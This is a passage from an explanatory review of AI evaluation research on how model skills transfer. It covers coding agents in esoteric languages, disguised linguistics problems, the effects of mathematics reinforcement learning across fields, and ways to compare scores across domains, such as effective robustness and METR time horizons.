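| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice barely helped, so failing to think of generators wasn't the agents' main obstacle. The code helped two of the three agents greatly. For Brainfuck, it included functions for arithmetic and for printing decimal numbers, which many of the problems need, so the agents had much less of the hardest work to do themselves. The improvement in Befunge-98 is harder to explain, because the only file listed for that language is a simulator for testing programs, and the agents could already test their programs with the benchmark's own interpreter.

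Allowing more test runs also helped only some agents. Claude Opus 4.6 solved more problems as Sharma and colleagues raised the limit from three runs per problem to unlimited, but Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom throughout.

### Is a generator transfer or a way round the test?

One view is that an agent avoids the skill being tested when it writes a Python program to generate the Brainfuck. It does most of its thinking in Python, where its training was heaviest, and when it has to write Brainfuck itself, it fails most of the problems it could solve in Python. On this view, the 99% score measures how well the agent can turn an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, which won't help in fields where no such conversion exists, such as diagnosing a disease with few published cases.

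The other view is that using Python to generate Brainfuck is what transfer looks like in a skilled programmer. People rarely write processor instructions themselves. They write in a convenient language and let a compiler translate. The agent still has to learn the rules of Brainfuck, because a generator built on a misunderstanding produces programs that fail. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results are good evidence that skill in Python isn't enough. It scores within half a point of Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, so it is about as good at that kind of Python work, yet it solved only 12 Brainfuck problems to Opus's 64.

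The second view is a more convincing description of what the agents did, but the first is right about a limit on what the score proves. Which tools to permit depends on the question. A company that wants an agent to work in its own in-house language should allow every tool, since its staff would use generators too. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can reason in a new notation should forbid generators but allow the interpreter and the command line. By that standard, GPT-5.4's 29 solved problems suggest partial transfer, since it solved only 2 from documentation alone and 80 in Python. In either case, the model should have the same tools for the familiar and unfamiliar halves of each pair.

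### Rare, or just hard?

Writing Brainfuck would be slow and error-prone even for someone who had read thousands of programs in it, so the low scores may reflect the language's difficulty more than its rarity. Sharma and Chopra partly agree, describing the strange syntax as a more important source of difficulty than the shortage of training data. They have no scores from people, though one of them solved most of the problems with only the documentation and an interpreter. This proves that those problems have solutions, but not that the solutions are easy to find.

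Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone doesn't usually reduce strong models to scores near zero. AI systems have solved olympiad problems and made new mathematical discoveries. Models also do well in Rust, a conventional programming language that is less common than Python. When models were tested on analysing deeply nested mathematical functions, their scores fell gradually as the nesting grew. Sharma and Chopra conclude that scarcity is probably the main cause, but concede that proving it would take a controlled experiment with an invented language.

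The reply shows that models can do difficult things in familiar media, but not that Brainfuck would be easy if it were familiar. A comparison with Rust can't settle this, because Rust is both more common and easier to write. The scores by language are also evidence against rarity as the main explanation. Brainfuck has more than 20 times as many labelled repositories as Befunge-98, yet the best score in the March study was lower in Brainfuck. With tools, five of the six agents did better in Shakespeare, the rarest of the four languages, than in Brainfuck, the most common. Four or five languages are too few to rule out an effect of rarity, but among these the difficulty of the language clearly matters more.

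The proxy is also rough, because labels are optional and a repository labelled "whitespace" may have nothing to do with the Whitespace language. When Sharma and colleagues compared the number of files in a public collection of code, they found Brainfuck about 100,000 times rarer than Python, whereas the ratio based on repository labels was 340. A ratio may also be the wrong measure, since a model might learn Brainfuck's eight commands from 2,000 repositories however much Python it has seen.

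Similarity to a known language probably matters as well. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) tested other obscure languages, including Pyth, an abbreviated relative of Python. Sharma and Chopra report that worked examples raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%, a much larger gain than in their own five languages. A model can apply much of its knowledge of Python to Pyth, but hardly any to a language that works on a row of memory cells.

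### Disguising a real language

A tester can make a field unfamiliar without making it much harder by disguising one that the model knows. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives words or sentences in a language with their translations, and the student has to work out the rules and translate new ones. The problems require no knowledge of the language, but a model that already knows Welsh, for example, can skip the reasoning. The researchers therefore replaced the letters of each language with other letters, in up to six ways per problem.

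Replacing letters at random could ruin a problem. In one about Turkish, for example, the ending for "without" changes with the last vowel of the word. It is *-siz* after *e* or *i* and *-suz* after *o* or *u*, so *şeker* (sugar) becomes *şekersiz* and *tuz* (salt) becomes *tuzsuz*. Swapping *e* with *o* and *i* with *u* turns these into *şokorsuz* and *tizsiz*, which still follow the rule. Swapping only *e* with *a* breaks up the natural vowel groups and makes the pattern much harder to find. Experts prevented this by writing replacement rules for each problem, and two former medallists at the international olympiad checked a sample.

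The best models scored about 59% on the original problems, but the highest score on the disguised ones was GPT-5's 48%. That score fell to 29% when the researchers counted only GPT-5's worst result among the versions of each question. Strange letters can slow people down too, so the researchers gave 172 people either the original or the disguised version of one of six fairly easy problems. The disguise lowered people's scores by 5.7 percentage points. On the same six problems, it lowered the models' average score by 8.6 points, but the reasoning models' average by only 5.8. The reasoning models' drop on easy problems may therefore reflect only the ordinary difficulty of reading an unfamiliar spelling.

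The rest of the evidence suggests that knowledge of the languages did inflate the original scores:

- Scores fell by nearly 60 points on problems in Japanese, Finnish and Italian. On the harder problems, the falls tended to be larger for languages with more speakers, which strange spelling alone wouldn't explain.
- When the researchers removed the example sentences needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly but only 2% of the disguised ones. It translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh with nothing to work from.
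- Scores fell by a similar amount on five new problems that nobody had yet published online, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation.

They also checked whether the disguises caused words to be split into unhelpful tokens. Giving one model, Aya-23-35B, the text letter by letter didn't raise its scores. But the model never got more than 9% right in any format, so this result is weak evidence about stronger models.

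### New problems in little-known languages

*The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the five individual problems from the July 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. The problems were new and involved languages with very little text online, such as Komnzo and Iquito. Members of the olympiad's jury marked five sets of AI answers by the same rules as the students' answers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, which would have earned a gold medal and fourth place. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, which would have earned silver. A combination of the best answers from four mid-sized open models scored 20.3.

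This is strong evidence that the best models can work out unfamiliar grammar from a few examples, but the problems have no matched familiar version for comparison. To estimate how much prior knowledge helped, the researchers hid the names of the languages and any background about them. Claude Opus 4.8's score on the automatic marking fell by 3.0 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 5.6, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 7.4. No single model's change was statistically significant, but the 95% interval for Claude ran from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 10, so a sizeable benefit from prior knowledge remains possible.

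Hiding a language's name also leaves its words unchanged, so a model may still recognize them. In a four-option quiz on the vocabulary of these languages, where guessing would score 25%, Claude Opus 4.8 got 53% right and GPT-5.6 Sol got 75%. Disguising the letters, as Khouja and colleagues did, would be a better check.

### Inventing new rules

A tester can invent a new language for the test, which can't be in any model's training data. The tester can also choose how hard the rules are, and people can take the test on equal terms with models. *Semantic Deception* used a table of made-up symbols, so the notation was new, but the rules of addition stayed the same.

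Changing a rule makes the errors more informative. Suppose *ket* means "multiply, and add 1 if both numbers are even". Then "tol ket mar vun bis rop" is 6 × 8 + 1 − 15, or 34. A model that answers 33 has probably fallen back on ordinary multiplication, while a model that gives another wrong answer may have misread the key or made an arithmetic mistake. The games in ARC-AGI-3 also have invented rules, but players must discover them rather than read them.

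Sharma and colleagues propose a purpose-built programming language as future work. Invented languages could also settle whether models do worse in rare languages because they have seen less of them. A researcher would create two languages with equally complex rules, train one model on many programs in the first and another on many programs in the second, and then test both models in both languages. If each model did much better in the language it had trained on, the difference would be due to exposure, because the rules are equally complex. Testers can't run this experiment on a finished commercial model, since they need to control its training data.

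## Does training on mathematics and code carry over to other fields?

A commercial model that is good at both mathematics and chemistry has probably trained on both, so nobody can tell from its scores whether one subject helped with the other. Researchers can find out by testing an open model in many fields, training it further on mathematics alone and repeating the tests. They don't need to know everything the model had learned before, because only the extra training changed between the two sets of scores. If the chemistry score rises by more than chance would explain, the mathematics training caused it.

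### The same problems, two models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a study from October, trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base is a base model, which means it had only learned to predict text. Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT had also learned to follow instructions. The researchers used reinforcement learning for 200 steps, and in each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems. Some of the scores before and after, in per cent, were:

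| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
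| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Qwen improved on all four mathematics tests. Gemma improved on three and barely changed on the fourth. On eight of the 14 tests in other fields, including planning, one model improved and the other got worse, although both had trained on the same mathematics problems. In six of those eight, both scores changed by at least 2 points. In the other two, at least one score changed by less than a point.

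Researchers call a loss of this kind forgetting, although the model may still have the knowledge. One ToolUse question asked for five facts about axolotls. The original Qwen called the fact-finding tool once, correctly. After training, it made the same call, then invented further turns of the conversation and repeated the call, so the grader marked it wrong. Other losses look more like poorer judgement. Given a passage that dated *Arthur's Magazine* to the 1840s, the original Qwen rejected the claim that *First for Women* had started earlier, but the trained Qwen accepted it.

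The researchers also trained a second copy of Qwen on the mathematics problems plus 5,000 coding problems. It scored 30.2% on CodeContests, compared with 23.6% for the copy trained only on mathematics. Its AIME 2024 score rose further, to 46.2%, but its ToolUse and IFEval scores were slightly lower than the first copy's.

### Copying worked solutions

Cheng and colleagues also trained both original models to imitate 40,000 worked solutions that reached the correct answer, all generated by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Imitation raised Qwen's AIME 2024 score to 63.0%, almost double the result from reinforcement learning. But outside mathematics, Qwen's scores fell on 10 of the 14 tests and Gemma's fell on all 14.

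Lost knowledge can't explain all of these drops. Both models scored 0.0% on HaluEval, which asks whether an answer contains false information. A model that knew nothing could still get about half of these yes-or-no questions right by guessing, so the trained models had probably stopped giving a usable yes or no. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, was also 50 times higher for imitation than for reinforcement learning, which may explain part of the difference between the methods.

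Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, had reported a more favourable result for reinforcement learning. They used the same Qwen model and collection of problems. Reinforcement learning raised the model's scores on all eight tests outside mathematics, while imitation lowered them on all four that needed little reasoning. Imitation also changed the model's writing much more. After imitation, 158 tokens in a reply to a request for a resignation email had a different rank in the original model's predictions, including stray words such as "Hmm" and "Wait". After reinforcement learning, 14 did. This makes sense because reinforcement learning rewards text that the model already tends to write, while imitation trains it to copy another model's text.

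Huan and colleagues summarised their results in a transferability index. For each test, they divided the gain by the starting score, averaged these relative gains within each group of tests and calculated

index = 100 × (average relative gain outside mathematics) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

After reinforcement learning, the index for other tests of reasoning was 79.6, which suggests that most of the improvement carried over, but this figure depends heavily on one test, ACPBench. The model's ACPBench score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%, which is so large because the starting score was very low. The other three tests gained 7% to 37%, so ACPBench accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the average gain. Cheng and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 54.3% on ACPBench, and with that starting score the index would be only about 14.

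Some scores also moved in opposite directions in the two studies. In the earlier one, reinforcement learning raised Qwen's scores by 0.8 points on IFEval and 5.0 on HaluEval, while in the later one it lowered them by 6.6 and 6.7. The training settings differed, and results can also vary between training runs, so a single run is weak evidence that mathematics helps or harms a particular skill. Both studies support the narrower conclusion that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than imitation, at least with the settings they used.

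Results from other experiments are just as mixed. In *CARE-RL* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen3-4B's mathematics average from 53.5% to 61.7% but lowered its averages for chat and instruction-following by about 1 point each. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports that losses outside mathematics persisted throughout training while the gains in mathematics grew. But *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that training on mathematics helped in every other field it tested, although its figures are guaranteed minimums rather than measured scores.

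The method of mathematics training may also affect how well it carries over. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that one form of mathematics training raised a model's score on a search test by 1.7 points, while training with fixed retrieved material lowered models' scores.

### Which fields help which

In *When Domains Interact* (February 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues trained four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from a different field: mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The puzzles were of 36 types. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained on each test.

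| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on any of the fields raised the mathematics score by at least 18 points. Logic puzzles such as knights and knaves can't teach a model much algebra, so the researchers suggest that the model had already learned the mathematics from the text it was first trained on, and that any reinforcement learning helps it use that knowledge. Scores on logic and puzzles rose much more from training on the same kind of problem than from training on other fields.

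The science gains are less impressive than they look. Guessing among the four options on GPQA, the science test, gives 25%, but the model scored only 8% to 11% before training, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. After training on mathematics it scored 19.6%, still worse than guessing, so it may have learned little more than to end its answer with one of the four letters.

Yang and colleagues then trained models on two fields in sequence. They measured these scores in a separate evaluation, where the mathematics scores were higher than during training:

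| Training | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| One field only | 82.8% | 38.3% |
| Mathematics, then science | 83.3% | 40.8% |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8% | 25.4% |

Mathematics training therefore raised the science score of an untrained model but lowered the score of a model that had just trained on science by 12.9 points. The effect depends on what the model could already do, which may be why Qwen and Gemma responded differently in the October study. Qwen was a base model and could gain a lot by learning to answer questions properly, while Gemma had already learned this and its score had further to fall. Testing that explanation would require training the base version of Gemma too.

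Training on the fields together avoided most of the damage to performance. A model trained on a mix of mathematics, science and logic averaged 71.9% across the three. Training on them one after another produced averages between 56.3% and 70.0%, depending on the order. Logic gained the most from mixing, rising to 95.4% from 88.1% with training on logic alone. The study used only one small model and doesn't explain why the fields interact as they do.

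Training on mathematics can carry over less well than training on other fields, even though developers rely on it heavily. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, trained small models on six fields and found mathematics among the least transferable. Training on tables raised scores on a test of simulation by 14.6 points, while the same amount of training on mathematics raised them by 5.0.

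### Training on games

*GlyphBench*, a September study by Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), compared training on mathematics and code with training on games, a less common source. The researchers converted puzzles, arcade games and other game worlds into grids of text symbols. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of these games, another on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 coding problems. Each copy then made three attempts at each of 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection that includes algebra, geometry, graphs and games.

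| Training | Accuracy with up to 32,768 tokens per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Code | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

The copy trained on games scored 1.2 points higher than the copy trained on mathematics, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.0. That interval accounts for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs, and each copy was trained only once. The order also depends on the token limit. The mathematics copy came first with limits of about 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, and the difference was inconclusive at 16,000. Given three attempts at each problem, the mathematics copy also solved slightly more problems at least once.

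Much of the gain over the untrained model may come from reaching the token limit less often. The untrained model reached it in 22.6% of its attempts and the games copy in 6.5%. If almost none of the cut-off answers were correct, the untrained model got about 72% of its finished answers right and the games copy about 68%. The games copy probably finished more of the hard problems, so its reasoning may still have improved. The mathematics and code copies also reached the limit less often than the untrained model, so finishing more answers doesn't explain the differences between the three kinds of training.

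Reasoning Gym contains games and spatial puzzles, which are similar to what the games copy had practised. Its gains disappeared on tests less like its training. Its accuracy on recent mathematics competitions was 78.6% before training and 78.4% after. On two sets of real software faults, its accuracy changed by −2.4 and +0.9 points, and neither change was statistically significant.

### Higher accuracy on fewer problems

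A model's accuracy in a field can rise while the range of problems it can solve shrinks. Researchers can detect this with pass@*N*, the share of problems the model solves at least once in *N* attempts.

Suppose a model solves two of a test's four problems 40% of the time and the other two 5% of the time. Its Pass@1, or ordinary accuracy, is 22.5%. Its Pass@100, the share of problems it solves at least once in 100 attempts, is nearly 100%, because the chance of failing all 100 attempts at a 5% problem is only 0.6%. Training then raises the first two success rates to 90% and lowers the other two to zero. Pass@1 doubles to 45%, but Pass@100 falls to 50%.

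Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. The researchers concluded that training made existing solutions more likely without adding new kinds of reasoning. To check for lucky guesses, they read the base model's correct solutions to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of them.

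Cheng and colleagues made 1,024 attempts at every problem. On AIME 2024, mathematics training raised Qwen's Pass@1 from 15.7% to 33.5% and lowered its Pass@1024 from 90.0% to 83.3%. The drop in Pass@1024 is weak evidence that training narrowed the range of problems Qwen can solve, because it comes from only two of the test's 30 problems. The base model had solved one of them three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. On AIME 2025, the trained model solved two more problems than the base model. Neither two-problem difference is statistically significant.

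The results on GPQA are no more helpful. The base model's Pass@1024 was 100%, but lucky guesses among four options could explain that.

Programming problems give better evidence, because a guessed program won't pass the tests. After training on mathematics and code, Qwen's Pass@1 on CodeContests rose from 19.7% to 31.6%, but the number of problems it solved at least once fell from 238 to 228, out of 377. It lost 22 problems and gained 12, a split that could be chance. Chance can't explain the loss of one problem, which asks for the sum of the differences between every pair in a long list of numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list first. The trained model failed every time because all its programs were too slow.

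Mathematics training widened the range of BoxNet puzzles that Qwen and Gemma could solve, so training does not always narrow a model's range. In each of the 100 puzzles, the model plans how to move coloured boxes to their targets, sometimes through a required intermediate square. Qwen's Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's Pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, but its Pass@1024 rose from 16% to 30%. Gemma still solved all 16 puzzles that it could solve before, though less often, and it solved 14 new ones. If training had no effect on Gemma's range, 14 gains and no losses would occur by chance in about one in 8,000 tests.

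Even this doesn't prove that Gemma learned a new way to plan, because a model that fails 1,024 times may still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%. Training may only have made an existing ability more reliable. The distinction matters little to a user, since on one puzzle Gemma went from no successes to 749 in 1,024 attempts.

Developers can also deliberately widen the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that, before reinforcement learning, gives the model a teacher's guidance on problems at the edge of its ability. The method raised both Pass@1 and Pass@256 in models from three families.

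### A change in preferred strategies

Cheng and colleagues propose one mechanism for both the transfer and the changes in range:

1. The model first chooses a strategy for a problem, such as algebra or an exhaustive search, and then carries it out.
2. Reinforcement learning makes the strategies that solve the training problems more likely.
3. The new preferences spread to other problems, most strongly to those that the model represents internally in a similar way.
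4. On a new problem, the model ends up choosing only among the strategies with the most support from training, in the same proportions as before.

For a new problem, the chance of choosing a strategy that works becomes

(original probability of strategies that training favours and that work here) / (original probability of all strategies that training favours)

Suppose a model chooses algebra 50% of the time, working backwards 20% and exhaustive search 30%, and training eliminates exhaustive search while keeping the other two in the same ratio. If a new problem can only be solved by working backwards, the model's chance of choosing the right strategy rises from 20% to 29% (20/70). If the problem needs an exhaustive search, the chance falls from 30% to zero, even though the model's skill at carrying out each strategy hasn't changed. In this account, imitation causes more forgetting than reinforcement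 learning because it reinforces only the strategies in the worked solutions, while reinforcement learning rewards any strategy that succeeds.

To look for such a change, the researchers compared 16 answers from the original Qwen with 16 from the mathematics-trained version on each of 240 questions. GPT-5.6 Luna grouped the answers by strategy, and GPT-5.6 Sol checked the groups. The original used an average of 3.24 strategies per question and the trained model used 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the original's 16. The original may also use these strategies occasionally, since a strategy it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

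This is good evidence that Qwen's preferences changed, but weaker evidence that the change caused the forgetting. All 240 questions came from tests of mathematics, science and programming, where Qwen's accuracy had mostly improved. The researchers didn't count strategies on ToolUse or IFEval, where its accuracy had fallen. The repeated axolotl request also looks more like a bad habit than a choice of reasoning strategy.

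The mathematical proof relies on strong assumptions:

- The model has a fixed list of strategies. Training can change how often it uses them but can't add one, so the proof can't settle whether real training creates new strategies.
- The model's internal representation of each problem stays fixed, and only the weights that turn it into choices change. Real training changes both.
- The training problems are distinct enough for the model to learn each one without disturbing the others.
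- Training moves in tiny steps until nothing changes any more, with a very small penalty for departing from the original model.
- To predict accuracy on a new problem, the proof also assumes that training doesn't change how well the model carries out each strategy there. The result about Pass@N goes further and assumes that a workable strategy always succeeds.

Under these assumptions, the proof shows that a change of preferences alone can produce gains, losses and a wider or narrower range. It can't predict in which fields a real model will lose ability, because nobody has a list of the model's strategies or knows which ones each problem needs.

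### From small models to frontier systems

The main experiments used models of about 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the gains and losses probably won't be the same size in frontier models. A small base model can gain 10 points just by learning to finish its answers, which a frontier model already does. Developers also train the largest models on many fields, and the February results suggest that mixing fields prevents some of the damage from training on one at a time.

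*ROSS* (2026) found small, mostly positive effects in a somewhat larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. The model was retrained on a selection of its own earlier attempts. Retraining on mathematics raised two coding scores by 2.2 and 3.9 points and an instruction-following score by 1.3. Retraining on code lowered one mathematics score by 1.8 points and raised two others by 1.6 and 2.7. Because the method differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, these results don't show whether the model's size affected the outcome. Testing that would require giving the same training to several sizes of one model.

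The unpredictability is more likely to carry over than the exact numbers. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to Qwen's scores over the first 200 training steps and used the curves to forecast scores up to step 350. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less reliable for coding and planning. If a developer reports that a new model is better at mathematics, a user who needs it for planning still has to test its planning.

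## How can scores in different fields be compared?

Matched pairs work for languages and notations, but nobody can turn a chemistry question into a legal one. If a model scores 80% on a chemistry test and 50% on a law test, the model may be weaker at law, or the law test may be harder. To tell which, researchers have looked for a common scale, using other models' scores, the time people need for the same tasks, and statistical estimates of each question's difficulty.

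### Comparing a model with the trend

If most models that score 80% on the chemistry test score about 50% on the law test, there is nothing unusual about this one. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned this idea into a measure called effective robustness. Let acc₁ be a model's accuracy on the familiar test and acc₂ its accuracy on the unfamiliar one. Let β(*x*) be the unfamiliar score that the trend across many models predicts for a model with a familiar score of *x*. Then

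effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

To find the trend, the researchers converted each accuracy *a* to log(*a* / (1 − *a*)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and fitted a straight line to the results. This helps because accuracy can't go above 100%, but a line fitted to raw percentages eventually would.

Suppose the line for the two invented tests means that a model's odds on a law question are a quarter of its odds on a chemistry question. A score of 80% in chemistry is odds of 4 to 1, so the trend predicts even odds, or 50%, in law. Three models might compare like this:

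| Model | Chemistry | Law | Law score predicted by the trend | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| B | 90% | 62% | 69% | −7 points |
| C | 60% | 35% | 27% | +8 points |

Model B has the best law score but does worse than its chemistry score predicts, while Model C has the worst law score but does better than predicted. Someone who needs legal answers should still choose B, because effective robustness measures how well a skill carried over, not how good the model is. Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness and accuracy can differ in this way in tests on video frames. On one such test, models trained to resist deliberately harmful changes to images scored an average of 6.7 points above the trend, but among models of one common design, the same training lowered accuracy by an average of 8.5 points.

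A model on the trend line may still have transferred its skill poorly. If every model is poor at applying what it knows to law, the trend line will reflect that weakness, and the law test will look hard. Scores from people can help show whether the test is hard or the models transfer their skill poorly, as they did in the image tests where the method began.

### New versions of old image tests

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new versions of two standard tests of image recognition, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The falls were very regular. On ImageNet, in percentages, the new scores followed

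new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

For example, the model ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the original, so the formula predicts 66.7%, and it actually scored 67.0%.

Each extra point a model scored on the original test came with 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10. This suggests that the old scores were not inflated by the almost ten years developers had spent tuning their models on the original tests, since inflation would have left the newest models with the smallest gains on the new versions. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and showed that they could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by choosing only the easiest images. The new images were harder only for the models, since people score about the same on both versions.

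Taori and colleagues then tested 204 models on ImageNet and related test sets. Among the more accurate models, those clearly above the line had mostly trained on far more data, and they were only 1 to 2 points above it. One model trained on 300 million images was slightly below the line, though. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied more than 3,000 models in *Accuracy on the Line* and found straight lines for satellite photographs and several other kinds of image too. Longer training, different settings or more data from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it.

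Language models can follow the same pattern. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) compared models' scores on the reading test SQuAD with their scores on four new sets of questions. Lines fitted to these scores accounted for 89% to 99% of the variation between models.

### When the trend breaks down

A model's score on familiar data sometimes predicts almost nothing about its score on unfamiliar data. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue slides and tested them on slides from a hospital outside the training data. Models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals' slides were anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% accurate on the new hospital's. The new hospital's slides differed mainly in how the staff had stained and photographed the tissue.

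Misleading clues in the training data can curve or even reverse the straight-line relation between scores on familiar and unfamiliar data. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a curve when such clues are present, even after the scores are converted. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes an experiment with handwritten digits in which color was a clue to the right answer and some training labels were wrong. Among models trained until they fitted even the wrong labels, those that scored better on the familiar data did worse on images where color was a poorer clue.

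Comparisons also depend on how the questions were chosen. ImageNet-A, one of the tests used by Taori and colleagues, contains only photographs that the model ResNet-50 had misidentified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while scores rose steeply with accuracy among more accurate models, so the trend bent sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy. The same can happen with any test whose makers keep only the questions that current models fail.

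For chatbots, the most serious problem is that the models have different training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fits separate lines to two groups of models, each trained on a different image collection, because a test familiar to one group may be unfamiliar to the other. With commercial language models, outsiders rarely know which group a model belongs to. A model that seems unusually good at law for its chemistry score may just have been trained on more legal text.

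The models' scores on the familiar test also need to differ. The six coding agents tested on Brainfuck had similar scores on familiar Python projects, so no trend based on those scores could have predicted how widely their results varied in the unfamiliar languages.

### Human time as a common scale

People can attempt both chemistry and law problems, and the time they need is in minutes either way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses this to define a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. If *t* is the time a task takes people and *h* is the model's horizon, METR's formula for the chance of success is

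P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

The slope β (unrelated to the trend β above) sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the length divides the odds of success by e^β. METR found an average slope of about 0.6 on its own tasks, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.8. A model with a horizon of one hour would then succeed on 65% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

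Comparing horizons can reverse the ranking from raw scores. Suppose the chemistry problems take people 10 minutes each and the law problems take an hour. With a slope of 0.6, a score of 80% on the chemistry problems implies a horizon of about 50 minutes. A score of 50% on the law problems implies a horizon of 60 minutes, so the model is slightly better at law by this measure, despite the lower score.

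In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the formula to nine existing benchmarks. The results are now history, but they are still the broadest comparison of this kind:

| Field | 50% horizon of the best models | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, competition mathematics and programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
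| Self-driving cars (Tesla) | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

A model with a 100-minute horizon in programming would have had a horizon of only 1 to 2.5 minutes in computer use. Clumsy tools may explain part of that gap. On OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined. But models did about as badly on the other benchmark, WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying structure, so mouse clicks probably don't explain the whole gap.

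Many of the horizons were rough estimates. For some benchmarks, including OSWorld, METR had only an overall score, so it assumed a slope of 0.6 and estimated the horizon that would produce that score. The assumption matters most when a score is far from 50%. If a model solves 20% of a set of two-minute tasks, a slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of 24 seconds and a slope of 1.2 gives 54 seconds. An error of that size wouldn't eliminate a 40-fold difference between fields, but it could easily change the order of two fields with similar horizons.

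### Where longer tasks aren't harder

The scale works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. One reason to expect this is that long tasks usually have more steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. But when the task is to answer a question about a video, a longer video doesn't add steps to the reasoning. Someone may need to find only two moments in an hour of film.

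METR found that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos of under 2 minutes and 67.4% on those of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put its time horizon beyond 1,000 minutes of video, which is a poor measure of what it can do. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding a relationship between length and difficulty, METR tested GPT-4o-mini on a benchmark that records how much of each video a viewer needs to see to answer the question. Each doubling of the needed footage lowered the success rate by an estimated 0.9 percentage points, and the true effect could be zero.

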